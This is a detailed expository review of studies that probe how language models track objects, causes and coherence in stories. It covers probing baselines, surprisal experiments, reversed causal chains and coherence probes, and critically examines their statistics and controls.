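| Mary went to the kitchen. | Kitchen | Nobody | Unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | Kitchen | Mary | Kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | Garden | Mary | Garden |
| Mary put down the football. | Garden | Nobody | Garden |
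| Mary went to the office. | Office | Nobody | Garden |

The third sentence doesn't mention the football, so a reader has to infer that it is now in the garden. When Mary moves on in the last sentence, the reader has to understand that the football stays there.

The best decoders also connected their predictions from one sentence to the next. For each person or object, such a decoder chooses the sequence of states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, one per sentence, with the highest total score:

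$$\text{score} = \text{start}(s_1) + \sum_{k \ge 1} \text{fit}_k(s_k) + \sum_{k \ge 2} A(s_{k-1} \to s_k) + \sum_{k \ge 2} B_k(s_{k-1} \to s_k)$$

The first term scores the starting state, and the "fit" term scores each state using the hidden state at the end of sentence *k*. *A* scores each possible change of state the same way after every sentence, so it can capture that people usually stay where they are. *B* scores changes using the current hidden state, so after "Mary went to the garden" it can favour a change in Mary's location but not in John's.

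Liu tested the decoders on 1,200 stories:

| Decoder | Connection between sentences | Object locations correct | Whole stories correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, linear | None | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Direct, small neural network | *A* and *B* | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Combined, small neural network | Only the rule for objects | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| Combined, small neural network | The rule and *A* | 67.4% | 3.5% |
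| Combined, small neural network | The rule, *A* and *B* | 98.1% | 82.8% |
| Combined, BiLSTM | The rule, plus a network that reads the whole story in both directions | 99.6% | 92.3% |

The combined decoder got only 46.2% without *A* and *B*, and the direct decoder got 51.5% with them but without the rule, so neither the rule nor *A* and *B* was enough alone. The direct decoders trained on three labels per sentence, one for each object's location, whereas the combined decoders trained on seven, for four people and three holders, and never saw the object locations. The combined decoders also had a correct rule that Liu had written by hand, and far more adjustable numbers than the linear probe. The comparison therefore can't show how much any one of these differences contributed.

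The combined decoder with *A* and *B* was about as accurate without Qwen's hidden states, so the jump from 42.0% to 98.1% doesn't show that Qwen had kept track of the football in a form that the linear probe couldn't read. In a control experiment, Liu replaced the hidden states with the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors for its words before any layer has processed them. The decoder was then 98.5% accurate.

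Input embeddings contain nothing about earlier sentences. The decoder must therefore have stored the fact that Mary was still holding the football when she went to the garden, and the rule then updated the football's location to match hers. The decoder only needed each sentence to show who had gone where, or who had picked up or put down what. When it used Qwen's hidden states, Qwen needed only to gather that information at the end of the sentence.

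If the decoder does most of the tracking, a more capable language model shouldn't make much difference. The decoder's accuracy was indeed almost the same with hidden states from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (98.0%) as with those from the 7-billion-parameter model (98.1%). A version of the decoder that used only the sentences so far, without looking ahead in the story, still reached 97.3%.

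Qwen may still be able to track objects, either by holding the information at other tokens or by computing it when a question comes, as the models in the box experiments seemed to do. But the hidden state at the end of each sentence doesn't seem to encode everyone's location in an easily readable form. Without *A* and *B*, the small neural network located people correctly only 50.9% of the time, although the stories state every move outright. The linear probe's 42.0% is harder to interpret, because Liu reports the input-embedding control only for the combined decoder.

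### What the words alone can predict

Liu's control is a text-only baseline, which uses the words of the text but not the language model's processing of them. Story probes need this kind of control more than any other, because in most experiments the label follows from the text, sometimes with the help of general knowledge. A probe that can recover the words may therefore be able to work out the label. Random labels can be used to test for memorisation, and an untrained network to test whether training mattered, but neither control shows whether the hidden states offer more than the words do.

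*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the majority baseline and a classifier trained on the text. Comparing a probe with a text classifier can make a large difference. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions was 63.6% accurate, compared with 10.0% expected from guessing and 10.6% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But a classifier using weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the input embeddings reached 54.5%. The model's processing therefore accounted for about nine points of the probe's 54-point lead over guessing.

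In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes on short social scenarios consistently beat shuffled labels, but in some models or layers they did not beat a classifier based on the scenario's words. Probes did beat text classifiers in *Structured but Silent*, on requests with misleading wording. They got three properties of a request right at once 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers, including one that used sentence vectors from another model.

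A text-only baseline can also be too strong. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a powerful enough text classifier can match any probe, because the text contains all the information in the hidden states. If a capable language model read Ana's story and correctly explained the water, that wouldn't show that a smaller model's hidden states lacked the explanation. The fairest comparison uses the same kind of probe on the hidden states and the input embeddings.

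A well-designed minimal pair can help by making the inference too hard for the probe to make on its own. For example, if a linear probe got all four versions of the two-freezer story right, the network must already have combined the facts about the doors and the ice. A comparison with an untrained network would still be necessary, since random weights can sometimes combine facts in ways that help a linear probe.

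### Predicting the next event

Researchers can also use probes to look for events that a model hasn't written yet. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, gave four open-weight models the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. The models came from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families and had 24 to 32 billion parameters.

GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, picked out 23,355 important events and labelled the change in each as internal to a character, social (between characters), physical, or more than one of these. Three people checked the events from 30 OLMo stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of those events as important.

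Jung and colleagues used linear probes at the end of each event to predict the kinds of change in later events. They scored the probes by average precision, which reflects how well a probe ranks true cases above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a constant prediction scores the proportion of true cases.

For the main text-only predictors, they turned the story so far into a vector using Google's gemini-embedding-2 and trained the same kind of probe on it. One version used a single vector for all the text, and the other averaged the vectors for separate chunks. Since the embedding model processes language too, this is a much harder test than word counts. These are the average scores for the next event across the three kinds of change:

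| Model | Constant prediction | Word counts | Better of the two text vectors | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.539 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.542 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The hidden states did best in all four models, but the text vectors achieved 57% to 81% of the hidden states' improvement over a constant prediction. Another predictor, which used only the last three sentences, did slightly better than both main text predictors for every model except Gemma, but still worse than the hidden states.

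From the second event onwards, the probes never significantly beat both text predictors, and for Mistral's fifth event they did significantly worse than the chunk-based one. In every model, the probes beat a constant prediction for at least the next four events, but that doesn't by itself show that the models plan their stories well ahead. A story about a failing marriage probably makes further social changes likely, and a classifier can learn that from the text without any access to the model's plans.

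The hidden states' advantage in predicting the next event is better evidence that they offer something a text predictor doesn't. But the model is about to write that event, so its hidden states may already reflect what it is likely to write. A better text predictor might also close the gap. In either case, the probes predict only broad kinds of change, not a particular event or its cause.

Jung and colleagues then tested whether they could use a probe to change the stories. They added the direction from the probe for social events to the model's hidden states the whole time it wrote each new story. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength, this raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting the direction lowered it by 24. The highest strength had larger effects (up 26 points and down 33), but adding the direction left seven of 100 stories with no identifiable events.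 A random direction lowered the share by 7 to 8 points at these strengths, so the effect of a random direction can't explain the increases or the full size of the decreases.

Besides affecting social events, adding the direction at the second-highest strength reduced the share of internal changes by 7 points and the share of physical changes by 10. The direction clearly influences what kind of story OLMo writes, but because the researchers applied it throughout, the experiment doesn't show that OLMo normally uses it to choose the next event.

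The same method failed in Gemma, although Gemma's hidden states gave the best predictions of the next event. At moderate strength, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories broke down. At the two highest strengths, all of the stories broke down. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models may differ, or that the layer or intervention method they chose may not have suited Gemma.

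## Do models connect a cause to an effect stated several sentences later?

Researchers can test for a causal link without a probe by changing an early event in a story and seeing how a model responds to a later event that depends on it. They can measure the model's answer to a question or the probability it gives to the words of the later event.

### A cake without decorations

Hong and colleagues wrote their 21 stories for this kind of test. One version of the cake story says that Anne has decorations, another says that she has none, and a third doesn't mention them. About 74 words later, she adds star-shaped sprinkles to a frosted cake. Some of the denials are less direct. In another story, someone buys popcorn for everyone in one version, but in the denial version buys only drinks because nobody is hungry.

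The researchers had 251 people read three stories each, one passage at a time. People took about 23% longer to read the passage describing the later event when the story had denied the event's cause than when it had stated the cause. Leaving the cause out made no reliable difference, apparently because readers could fill it in from ordinary knowledge of baking.

Smooth reading doesn't prove that readers filled the gap, however. After each story, people rated how sure they were that each event had happened, from 0 to 7. For the early event, the average was 6.41 when the story stated it, 4.85 when the story omitted it and 3.67 when the story denied it. The ratings for the later event followed the same pattern (6.13, 4.91 and 3.79), although every version stated it. Hong and colleagues suggest that people reconsidered the story when questioned, and that an event that fits in easily may attract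 little attention and be harder to recall. Some readers may therefore never have thought about where the sprinkles came from.

### What the models predicted

Hong and colleagues then measured the surprisal of the later event in 20 models that process text from left to right and 15 that fill in blanks. These results are now dated, since the most capable model tested was a version of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had retired some of the models before the researchers finished their follow-up tests.

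None of the left-to-right models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, including GPT-2, reliably distinguished a denied cause from a stated one, but most of the larger ones did. The effect was clearest in text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, whose surprisal was about 80% higher after a denial. Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing so many models and acknowledge that most of the other results would not survive a correction. But the larger models also gave higher surprisal to contradictory sentences in a bigger set of stories by other researchers, so the finding doesn't depend on 21 stories alone. Fill-in-the-blank models showed no consistent effect across the two sets.

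The smaller models might have failed because the two events were too far apart. To check, Hong and colleagues deleted the text between them. Most of the smaller models still failed, but the effect also disappeared in GPT-3.5. The shortened stories no longer made much sense. In one, a traveller checks in her luggage and immediately picks it up at baggage claim. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether distance was the problem.

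The models differed most from people when the story left the cause out. The 2023 preprint by Hong and colleagues gives GPT-3's figures for the cake:

| Decorations | Probability of "added" | Surprisal of "added star-shaped sprinkles" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 9% | 20.31 |
| Omitted | 2% | 27.94 |
| Negated | 1% | 27.98 |

The preprint describes the surprisals as averages per word, but they look more like totals for the phrase, because GPT-3 gave a probability of at least 95% to every token after "star". Either way, the sprinkles were much less surprising when the character had the decorations than when the story didn't mention them, and saying that the character lacked them made almost no further difference. For GPT-3, omitting the cause therefore had a similar effect to denying it, whereas for human readers it had a similar effect to stating it.

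All eight of the larger models that Hong and colleagues examined further also had reliably lower surprisal at the later event when the story stated its cause than when it left the cause out. None had reliably lower surprisal when the story left the cause out than when it denied the cause. In Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, surprisal was higher after an omission than after a denial.

### Does a denied cause still help to predict its effect?

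Hong and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use what they had learned about everyday routines. But they also mention that the result could have a simpler explanation, because a sentence about having no cake decorations still mentions decorations. That could make the word "sprinkles" more likely through association alone, while the denial makes it less likely. If the two effects roughly cancel out, surprisal will be about the same as when decorations are never mentioned, even in a model that has learned how people decorate cakes.

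The association is even stronger in some stories because the early and late events share an expression, such as "shopping cart". The 2024 version of the paper acknowledges this repetition, although the preprint describes the events as having no words in common.

The stated-cause and denied-cause versions both mention decorations, so comparing them supports the conclusion that the larger models detected the conflict. The comparison with the omitted-cause version is much weaker evidence about what the models had learned, because leaving out the cause changes the vocabulary as well as the situation. A better omitted-cause version would mention decorations without saying whether Anne has any, for instance by having her admire the ones on a neighbour's cake.

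Even an ideal predictor might behave somewhat like GPT-3 here. A writer who mentions that Anne has no decorations will probably return to the subject, perhaps by sending her out to buy some. If decorations haven't come up, Anne could do many things with a frosted cake besides adding star-shaped sprinkles. A reader can find the sprinkles natural without having expected them, but surprisal measures only how strongly the model expected those words.

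There is some direct evidence that surprisal leaves out part of what slows readers down. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) compares surprisal with a measure of how far a word's hidden state departs from the path of the preceding hidden states. On a collection of natural stories, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04), and each predicted reading times separately. Surprisal had the larger effect, at about 4% compared with less than 1%. The result is about reading in general, not causal links, but it is a reason not to treat surprisal as a complete substitute for reading time.

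Hong and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the denials. They asked questions such as "Are cake decorations available to Anne?" right after the early event and again just before the later one. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was more than 90% accurate on every form of the question. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that a failure to understand negation can't explain the larger models' results. However, a model can understand that Anne has no decorations and still associate decorations with sprinkles.

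An older GPT-3 model, davinci-002, did very badly on the questions about denials, but its surprisal was reliably higher after a denied cause than after a stated one, so the denial did affect its predictions. The model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so its wrong answers may reflect its ability to answer questions more than how it processed the story.

### Washing the dishes

A story can also make a cause more or less likely without stating or denying it. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 16 stories that linguists had written to study verb forms. In one story, Rob either "was washing" the dishes or "washed" them, depending on the version. Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a special vase. After several sentences about her terrible day, there is a sudden loud noise.

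The story doesn't explain the noise, so the reader has to infer a cause, such as Rob dropping a dish or Alisha knocking over the vase. Rob is the more likely cause if he is still at the sink, and in earlier experiments people attributed the noise to his washing-up more often after reading "was washing" than after reading "washed".

De Langis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 30 wordings of each prompt. They first checked whether the models understood the verb forms. The models read a story, such as the one about Lena on the stairs, and judged whether a short phrase about the result was true. The table gives the percentage of answers that were as expected, averaged over the stories. The human figures come from an earlier study.

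| Event | Phrase to judge | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models mostly treated Lena as having reached the bottom even when she was still running. They did no better overall when given the sentence without the story, so the story's length didn't cause the errors. The prompt included a worked example with the answer "True", but a bias towards that answer would have raised the 18%.

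The human scores suggest that the expected answers aren't obvious. "Was running" leaves open whether Lena arrived, so a careful reader might reasonably choose "can't decide", one of the options. Such caution doesn't explain the gap, though, because the models chose something other than true or false in only 9% of their responses.

### Is the washing-up still in mind?

The next experiment tested whether an unfinished event stays prominent as the story goes on. Psychologists often measure this by asking people to complete a partial word with whatever comes to mind. Someone who is still thinking about Rob is more likely to turn "DI _ _ _ _" into "DISHES". De Langis and colleagues gave the models similar partial words either soon after the early event or after the final surprise.

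Completions that matched the early event were on average 33% less frequent at the end of the story than earlier, and the difference between the two verb forms shrank. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike people, didn't keep the unfinished event in focus over a distance. They describe the earlier completions as roughly humanlike. But in their statistical appendix, which combines both positions, the models produced the matching word more often after "washed" (49%) than after "was washing" (41%), while people show the opposite pattern.

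The task is also awkward for language models because they process tokens instead of letters, so some failures may come from difficulty with spelling. And a model that doesn't produce "DISHES" can still attend to the sentence about the dishes if a later question makes it relevant.

In the last experiment, the models had to explain why there was a loud noise. They gave the early event as the cause in 35% of their answers when the verb described it as unfinished, and in 17% when the verb described it as complete. Verb form shifts people's explanations in the same direction. After "was washing", most models named Rob as the cause less often than people did, but the larger models came closer to the human rate.

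After "washed", about a third of people still blamed the early event, while every model blamed it much less often. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. De Langis and colleagues used an OpenAI model to classify the answers and told it to reject any answer that treated the event as completed. Read strictly, that instruction would exclude an answer such as "the dishes Rob had washed fell off the rack", even though the washing-up is given as the cause. One of the researchers classified 128 answers by hand and agreed closely with the automatic scores (an agreement score of 0.93), but this check would not reveal the problem if the researcher applied the same rule.

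No model came close to people in all three experiments. Llama 3.1 70B did well on the open question but not on the truth judgements or word completions. It may have inferred a plausible cause when asked, without having kept Rob's unfinished task in focus until then.

### Stories told backwards

Stories usually describe a cause before its effect, so a model could often identify the cause just by choosing the earlier event. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests for this shortcut. The paper first appeared in 2024 as *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, and the latest version adds a reasoning model and a more independent human check.

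The researchers had a language model invent events, joined 4 to 20 of them in a causal chain, and had the model write one sentence for each link. They told the model to make clear that the second event in each link would not have happened without the first, which is the necessity test. In half of the design the sentences follow the causal order, and in the other half they reverse it. One reversed story starts with a charity fundraiser that was possible because of a wine tasting, then explains that the wine tasting came about because of an art exhibition.

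Models then answered questions such as whether the art exhibition caused the fundraiser, directly or indirectly. Unlike the stories about Anne and Rob, these stories state every link between neighbouring events, so a model only has to follow the links in the right direction and combine them. The expected answers assume that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third, which is reasonable for stories this simple.

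GPT-4o was close to perfect when the stories followed the causal order, but much worse when they reversed it, especially on long chains. In the reversed stories, it often named the event that came first in the text as the cause. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, also did much worse on reversed stories.

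People had no such trouble recovering the links. Yamin and colleagues gave graduate students the stories and the names of the events and asked them to rebuild the chains. Two students worked on each story in a sample of 150, and both got the whole chain right for 98% of the stories. The models answered yes-or-no questions instead, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### When a story contradicts general knowledge

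A model could also ignore the story and answer from what it has learned about the world. In one of Yamin and colleagues' examples, a woman loses sleep because of a stressful job, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and her happiness sharpens her mind. The correct answer to "Did the stressful job lead to happiness?" is yes, although stressful jobs don't usually make people happy.

For a less contrived test, the researchers took cause-and-effect statements from CauseNet, a database compiled from the web. They had each model identify which causal relations were untypical, such as streambank erosion leading to higher prices. They then compared 100 stories containing relations the model had identified as untypical with 100 containing typical ones. A language model wrote some of the stories, and the others consist of sentences taken from the web. All the stories present events in causal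 order. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy with each method, including a third in which the model first arranged the events in a causal chain and a program then read the answers off the chain.

| Stories | Relation | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Chain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Expected | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | Unexpected | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
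| Sentences from the web | Expected | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web | Unexpected | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The fall from 99.8% to 67.2% is good evidence that GPT-4o often answered from general knowledge when the story implied a different answer. A story test should detect this confusion between a schema and a situation model.

The stories made from web sentences are less convincing, because the sentences don't always describe the same situation. One story links bankruptcy to bad credit, bad credit to rejection, and rejection to anger. But the rejection that follows bankruptcy is a lender turning down a loan, while the angry person is a bully who resents being rejected. The expected answer is right only if these are the same rejection. Someone who pictured the situation would have good reason to say that the bankruptcy didn't cause the anger, and would be marked wrong.

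### Why does drawing the chain help?

Building the chain first also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on backwards stories by about 50%, making them as easy as forwards ones. The model's direct answers often contradicted its own chain. The improvement disappeared when the model answered the question again with access to both its chain and the story.

Yamin and colleagues suggest that drawing the causal chain makes the model work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again makes it return to the shortcut. If so, GPT-4o could recover the causal links but didn't reliably use them when it answered.

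The instructions may account for part of the gain. For the CauseNet stories, the prompt instructed the model to arrange all the events in a single chain, where every event counts as a cause of every later one, so the model only had to get the order right. With the direct question, it also had to decide whether the two events were connected at all. A model that assigned a low probability to erosion raising prices could answer "no" to the direct question, but it still had to include both events in the chain.

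The results for branching stories fit this explanation. When one event had several effects, or several causes led to one effect, extracting the graph brought no clear improvement. The model also did better on direct questions about those stories, so it had less room to improve. A fairer comparison would tell the model in both tasks that the events form one chain.

This objection is weaker for the backwards stories. Knowing that the events form a chain isn't enough to tell which end comes first, yet GPT-4o usually got the direction right. It must have used the meaning of phrases such as "because of", at least when the task required it to put all the events in order.

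### Newer models and newer tests

The latest version of the study includes GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It did about as well on backwards stories as on forwards ones, and much better than the earlier models on stories that contradicted general knowledge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger of the earlier models, did worse than the Llama models on those stories, so training to reason seems to have mattered more than size.

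GPT-5 Thinking also made a few mistakes on forwards stories that simpler models got right. Yamin and colleagues see these mistakes as a sign that it was reasoning instead of relying on word order, but a few mistakes could have many explanations. Its success on backwards stories is much better evidence that it didn't use this shortcut. However, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so its answers don't show what it represented while reading.

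*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker, September 2026) used a task closer to a bridging inference. The study removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles, and had 20 open-weight models write the missing text. In Ana's story, a model might have to supply a sentence about the ice melting. Gemma 2 2B received the highest quality score, 4.02 out of 5, ahead of the far larger Llama 3.3 70B at 3.71. Prompting the models to reason step by step improved scores by only 0.6%.

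These results reveal little about causal links. The score combines five qualities, including fluency and informativeness, and causal structure is only part of one of them, narrative consistency. GPT-4.1-mini did the scoring, and two human judges agreed least about narrative consistency. Hossain and colleagues also limited each response to twice the length of the missing text. If that limit included reasoning, the models had almost no room to reason. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, although the study is more recent.

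*SemEval-2026 Task 12* controls more directly for word association. Systems have to choose the most plausible direct cause of a real event, using evidence spread across several texts. Some of the wrong options are closely related to the event but did not cause it, so a system that relied only on word association would often choose one of them.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Outside researchers may not be able to repeat the surprisal test on such models, since it requires the probability of each word in a given text. Hong and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface didn't provide those probabilities.

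## Do hidden states register that a later event contradicts an earlier one?

The studies of causal stories mostly tested models through their answers and predictions. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* also uses probes, on stories such as one in which a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger. The sentence about Mary's order is the same whether or not she is a vegetarian. If a probe can predict from the hidden state at the end of that sentence whether the order fits the story, the hidden state must contain some information from the earlier passage, though it is harder to work out what that information is.

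### Probes, predictions and ratings

The study uses 25 pairs of stories. Eighteen come from Rizzella and O'Brien's *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information* (2024), which measured people's reading times. The researchers wrote the other seven with help from Anthropic's language model Claude and revised them with feedback from psychologists. The researchers tested six open-weight models, two of which reason in writing before they answer.

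For each layer, the researchers trained one linear probe on the last token of the critical sentence (the cheeseburger order, in Mary's story) and another on the last token of the story. They also measured the critical sentence's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of its average surprisal per token, so a sentence that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8. They used 30 variations of the prompt to ask the models to judge each story's coherence, including on a scale from 1 to 7.

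The table shows how accurately each method separated coherent stories from incoherent ones, where guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the average ratings for the coherent and incoherent versions.

| Model | Probe, critical sentence | Probe, end of story | Perplexity | Model's own judgement | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 6.26 and 6.03 |
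| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2% | 81.7% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 6.47 and 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 72.0% | 6.63 and 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 70.7% | 6.21 and 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 84.5% | 51.7% | 6.17 and 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.2% | 62.5% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 6.17 and 5.00 |

The probes did well at the critical sentence and worse at the end of the story, although the information may still have been available at earlier tokens. The models' ratings were much less sensitive. Llama 70B rated the incoherent stories almost two points lower than the coherent ones, but Llama 8B rated the two almost the same. (The paper gives Llama 70B's gap as 1.66, but the averages it reports differ by 1.86.) The researchers conclude that models can register an incoherence internally without being able to report it reliably.

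This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples and read the hidden state at the right sentence, while the models had to find the problem without that help. One of the three wordings of the rating prompt also asked for the story's "quality", although it defined the scale in terms of coherence. There are no human ratings to compare with, and a person who assumed that Mary had decided to break her diet for once might reasonably give her story a 6.

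The researchers also conclude that reasoning didn't solve the problem. Qwen3 8B, for example, described a character's extra workouts before and after his walks as "a bit odd." But its ratings for the two kinds of story differed by 1.17 points, compared with 0.02 for Qwen2.5 7B, an earlier model of about the same size that doesn't reason in writing. The reasoning version of Llama 8B did no better than the ordinary one. With two small models and mixed results, the study can't show much about reasoning in general, and even less about the strongest models of late 2026.

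For Llama 8B, perplexity was slightly more accurate than the probe. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because the study doesn't explain how it converted perplexity into accuracy. Still, the result raises the possibility that the probe was detecting only that the sentence was improbable.

### Adding an explanation

An event can be surprising without contradicting anything. The study blurs this distinction in its materials. It defines a story as incoherent when no single consistent interpretation is possible, but one of its examples is a family caught in a rainstorm on holiday in the desert, which is unlikely but possible. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) examines a stricter kind of conflict, in which a model plays a character whose life has limits in time, including death. It measures the models' behaviour, such as how often they decline to answer.

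The first version of *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, from December 2025, acknowledged that its data couldn't separate unexpected events from incoherent ones. The conference version, published in March 2026, adds stories in which an explanation removes the conflict. In Mary's story, her friend Joan overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary, so she thought Mary loved cauliflower and wouldn't eat fried food. With this explanation, Mary's eating a cheeseburger no longer conflicts with anything true about her.

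The explained story is a good control because it repeats much of the incoherent story's wording. A probe that responds to "vegetarian" followed by "cheeseburger" should classify it as incoherent, while a probe that tracks coherence should not. Steiner (2011), in *Individual differences in updating information during reading*, reproduces an older version with the same overlap in wording, in which Joan tells everyone as a joke that Mary is a vegetarian.

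The researchers trained probes for each pair of conditions and reported the accuracy at the best layer:

| Model | Incoherent or coherent | Incoherent or explained | Coherent or explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 62% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 81% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 48% | 53% |

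A probe on Llama 70B's hidden states was 92% accurate at telling incoherent stories from coherent ones, but only 64% accurate when the coherent stories needed an explanation. The researchers suggest that the original probes were detecting unexpectedness, and that the models may rely on learned expectations about stories instead of building a situation model.

### Does unexpectedness explain the results?

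If the hidden states reflect only how unexpected the cheeseburger is, and it remains unexpected after the explanation, then incoherent and explained stories should be hard to separate, as the researchers found. But coherent and explained stories should be easy to separate, because the cheeseburger is unexpected only in the explained ones, and Llama 70B's probe scored just 54% on that comparison.

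If the hidden states reflected coherence instead, the 54% accuracy would make sense, since both kinds of story are coherent. But the probe should then have separated incoherent stories from explained ones much more accurately than 64%, so neither account predicts both results.

The explained stories might fall somewhere in between, with the cheeseburger a little unexpected but not as strange as in the incoherent version. This doesn't fit well either, as some arithmetic shows. Take the probe that separates incoherent from coherent stories with 92% accuracy, and apply it to the explained stories without retraining. Let *a* be the share of incoherent stories it labels correctly, *c* the share of coherent stories it labels correctly, and *q* the share of explained stories it labels incoherent. With equal numbers of each kind, its accuracies on the two comparisons that involve explained stories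 add up to:

$$\frac{a + (1-q)}{2} + \frac{c + q}{2} = \frac{a+c}{2} + \frac{1}{2} = 0.92 + 0.50 = 1.42$$

The unknown *q* cancels out, so the total is the same wherever the explained stories fall. The reported accuracies add up to only 1.18. If all three comparisons used similar stories, then the probes trained for these comparisons did worse overall than the original probe should have done without retraining. This seems to be at least partly because the new probes learned poorly from the explained stories. That could happen with so few examples, and it would reveal little about what the model represents.

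A better test would apply the original probe to the explained stories and report what fraction it labels incoherent. If the probe tracks coherence, that fraction should be close to its error rate on ordinary coherent stories. The researchers could also report the perplexity of the critical sentence after the explanation, which would show whether the models still assigned a low probability to the cheeseburger.

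### How much can 50 stories show?

The probes for Llama 70B and Qwen 72B differ by one mistake in 50 stories. The researchers averaged accuracy over ten folds, so Llama's 94.2% corresponds to three mistakes and Qwen's 95.8% to two.

The study doesn't state how many explained stories it used. If there were 25, each comparison would have 50 stories, and these would be the approximate 95% confidence intervals for Llama 70B:

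| Comparison | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent or coherent | 92% | 81% to 97% |
| Incoherent or explained | 64% | 50% to 76% |
| Coherent or explained | 54% | 40% to 67% |

With only 18 explained stories, the interval around 64% would widen to 48–78%. These intervals are rough because they treat the stories as independent, although matched stories share most of their text. They still suggest that the fall from 92% to 64% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 64% and 54% could easily be due to chance.

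Choosing the best of Llama 70B's 80 layers adds another uncertainty, because the highest score may be partly luck. If the hidden states contained no useful information and the layers behaved like ten independent attempts, the best one would average about 61% on 50 stories. If all 80 were independent, it would average about 67%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so 61% is more realistic, but even compared with that, 64% is weak evidence that the model distinguishes incoherent from explained stories at all. The 92% is far too high to be explained by the choice of layer.

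Choosing the best layer should also push a useless probe's score above 50%, yet half of the 12 scores involving explained stories are below that. The researchers may have chosen each layer by its accuracy at separating incoherent from coherent stories, then used it for the other comparisons. In that case, the choice wouldn't have inflated the 64%. Or they may have split matched stories between training and test folds, which could push a probe's accuracy below chance.

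### Settings and character traits

Three people sorted the 25 pairs by type of conflict, with good agreement (0.835). In 15 pairs, a character's behaviour conflicts with an established trait, as when Mary orders the cheeseburger. In the other ten, an event conflicts with the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant.

The researchers expected models to do better with settings, because general knowledge about restaurants or deserts applies to any story, whereas the fact that Mary is a vegetarian comes only from the story itself. The probes were generally more accurate for setting conflicts, and perplexity also rose more for them. The researchers take this as a sign that the models rely heavily on general knowledge.

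The perplexity result is weaker than it looks, because most of the difference between setting and trait conflicts comes from setting sentences being harder to predict even when they fit the story. On the original 18 pairs, Llama 70B's average perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for trait conflicts and from 16.0 to 31.3 for setting conflicts. The second increase is almost three times as large in absolute terms, but perplexity roughly doubled in both cases, which adds about 0.90 and 0.97 bits of surprisal per token, respectively. The proportional increase was larger for setting conflicts in four of the six models and smaller in Llama 8B and Qwen 72B.

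The probes are better evidence, since those for setting conflicts were more accurate despite having fewer training examples. But with only ten pairs, a single misclassified story changes accuracy by about five percentage points. The two types also overlap, because a model needs general knowledge to recognise that a vegetarian wouldn't order a cheeseburger.

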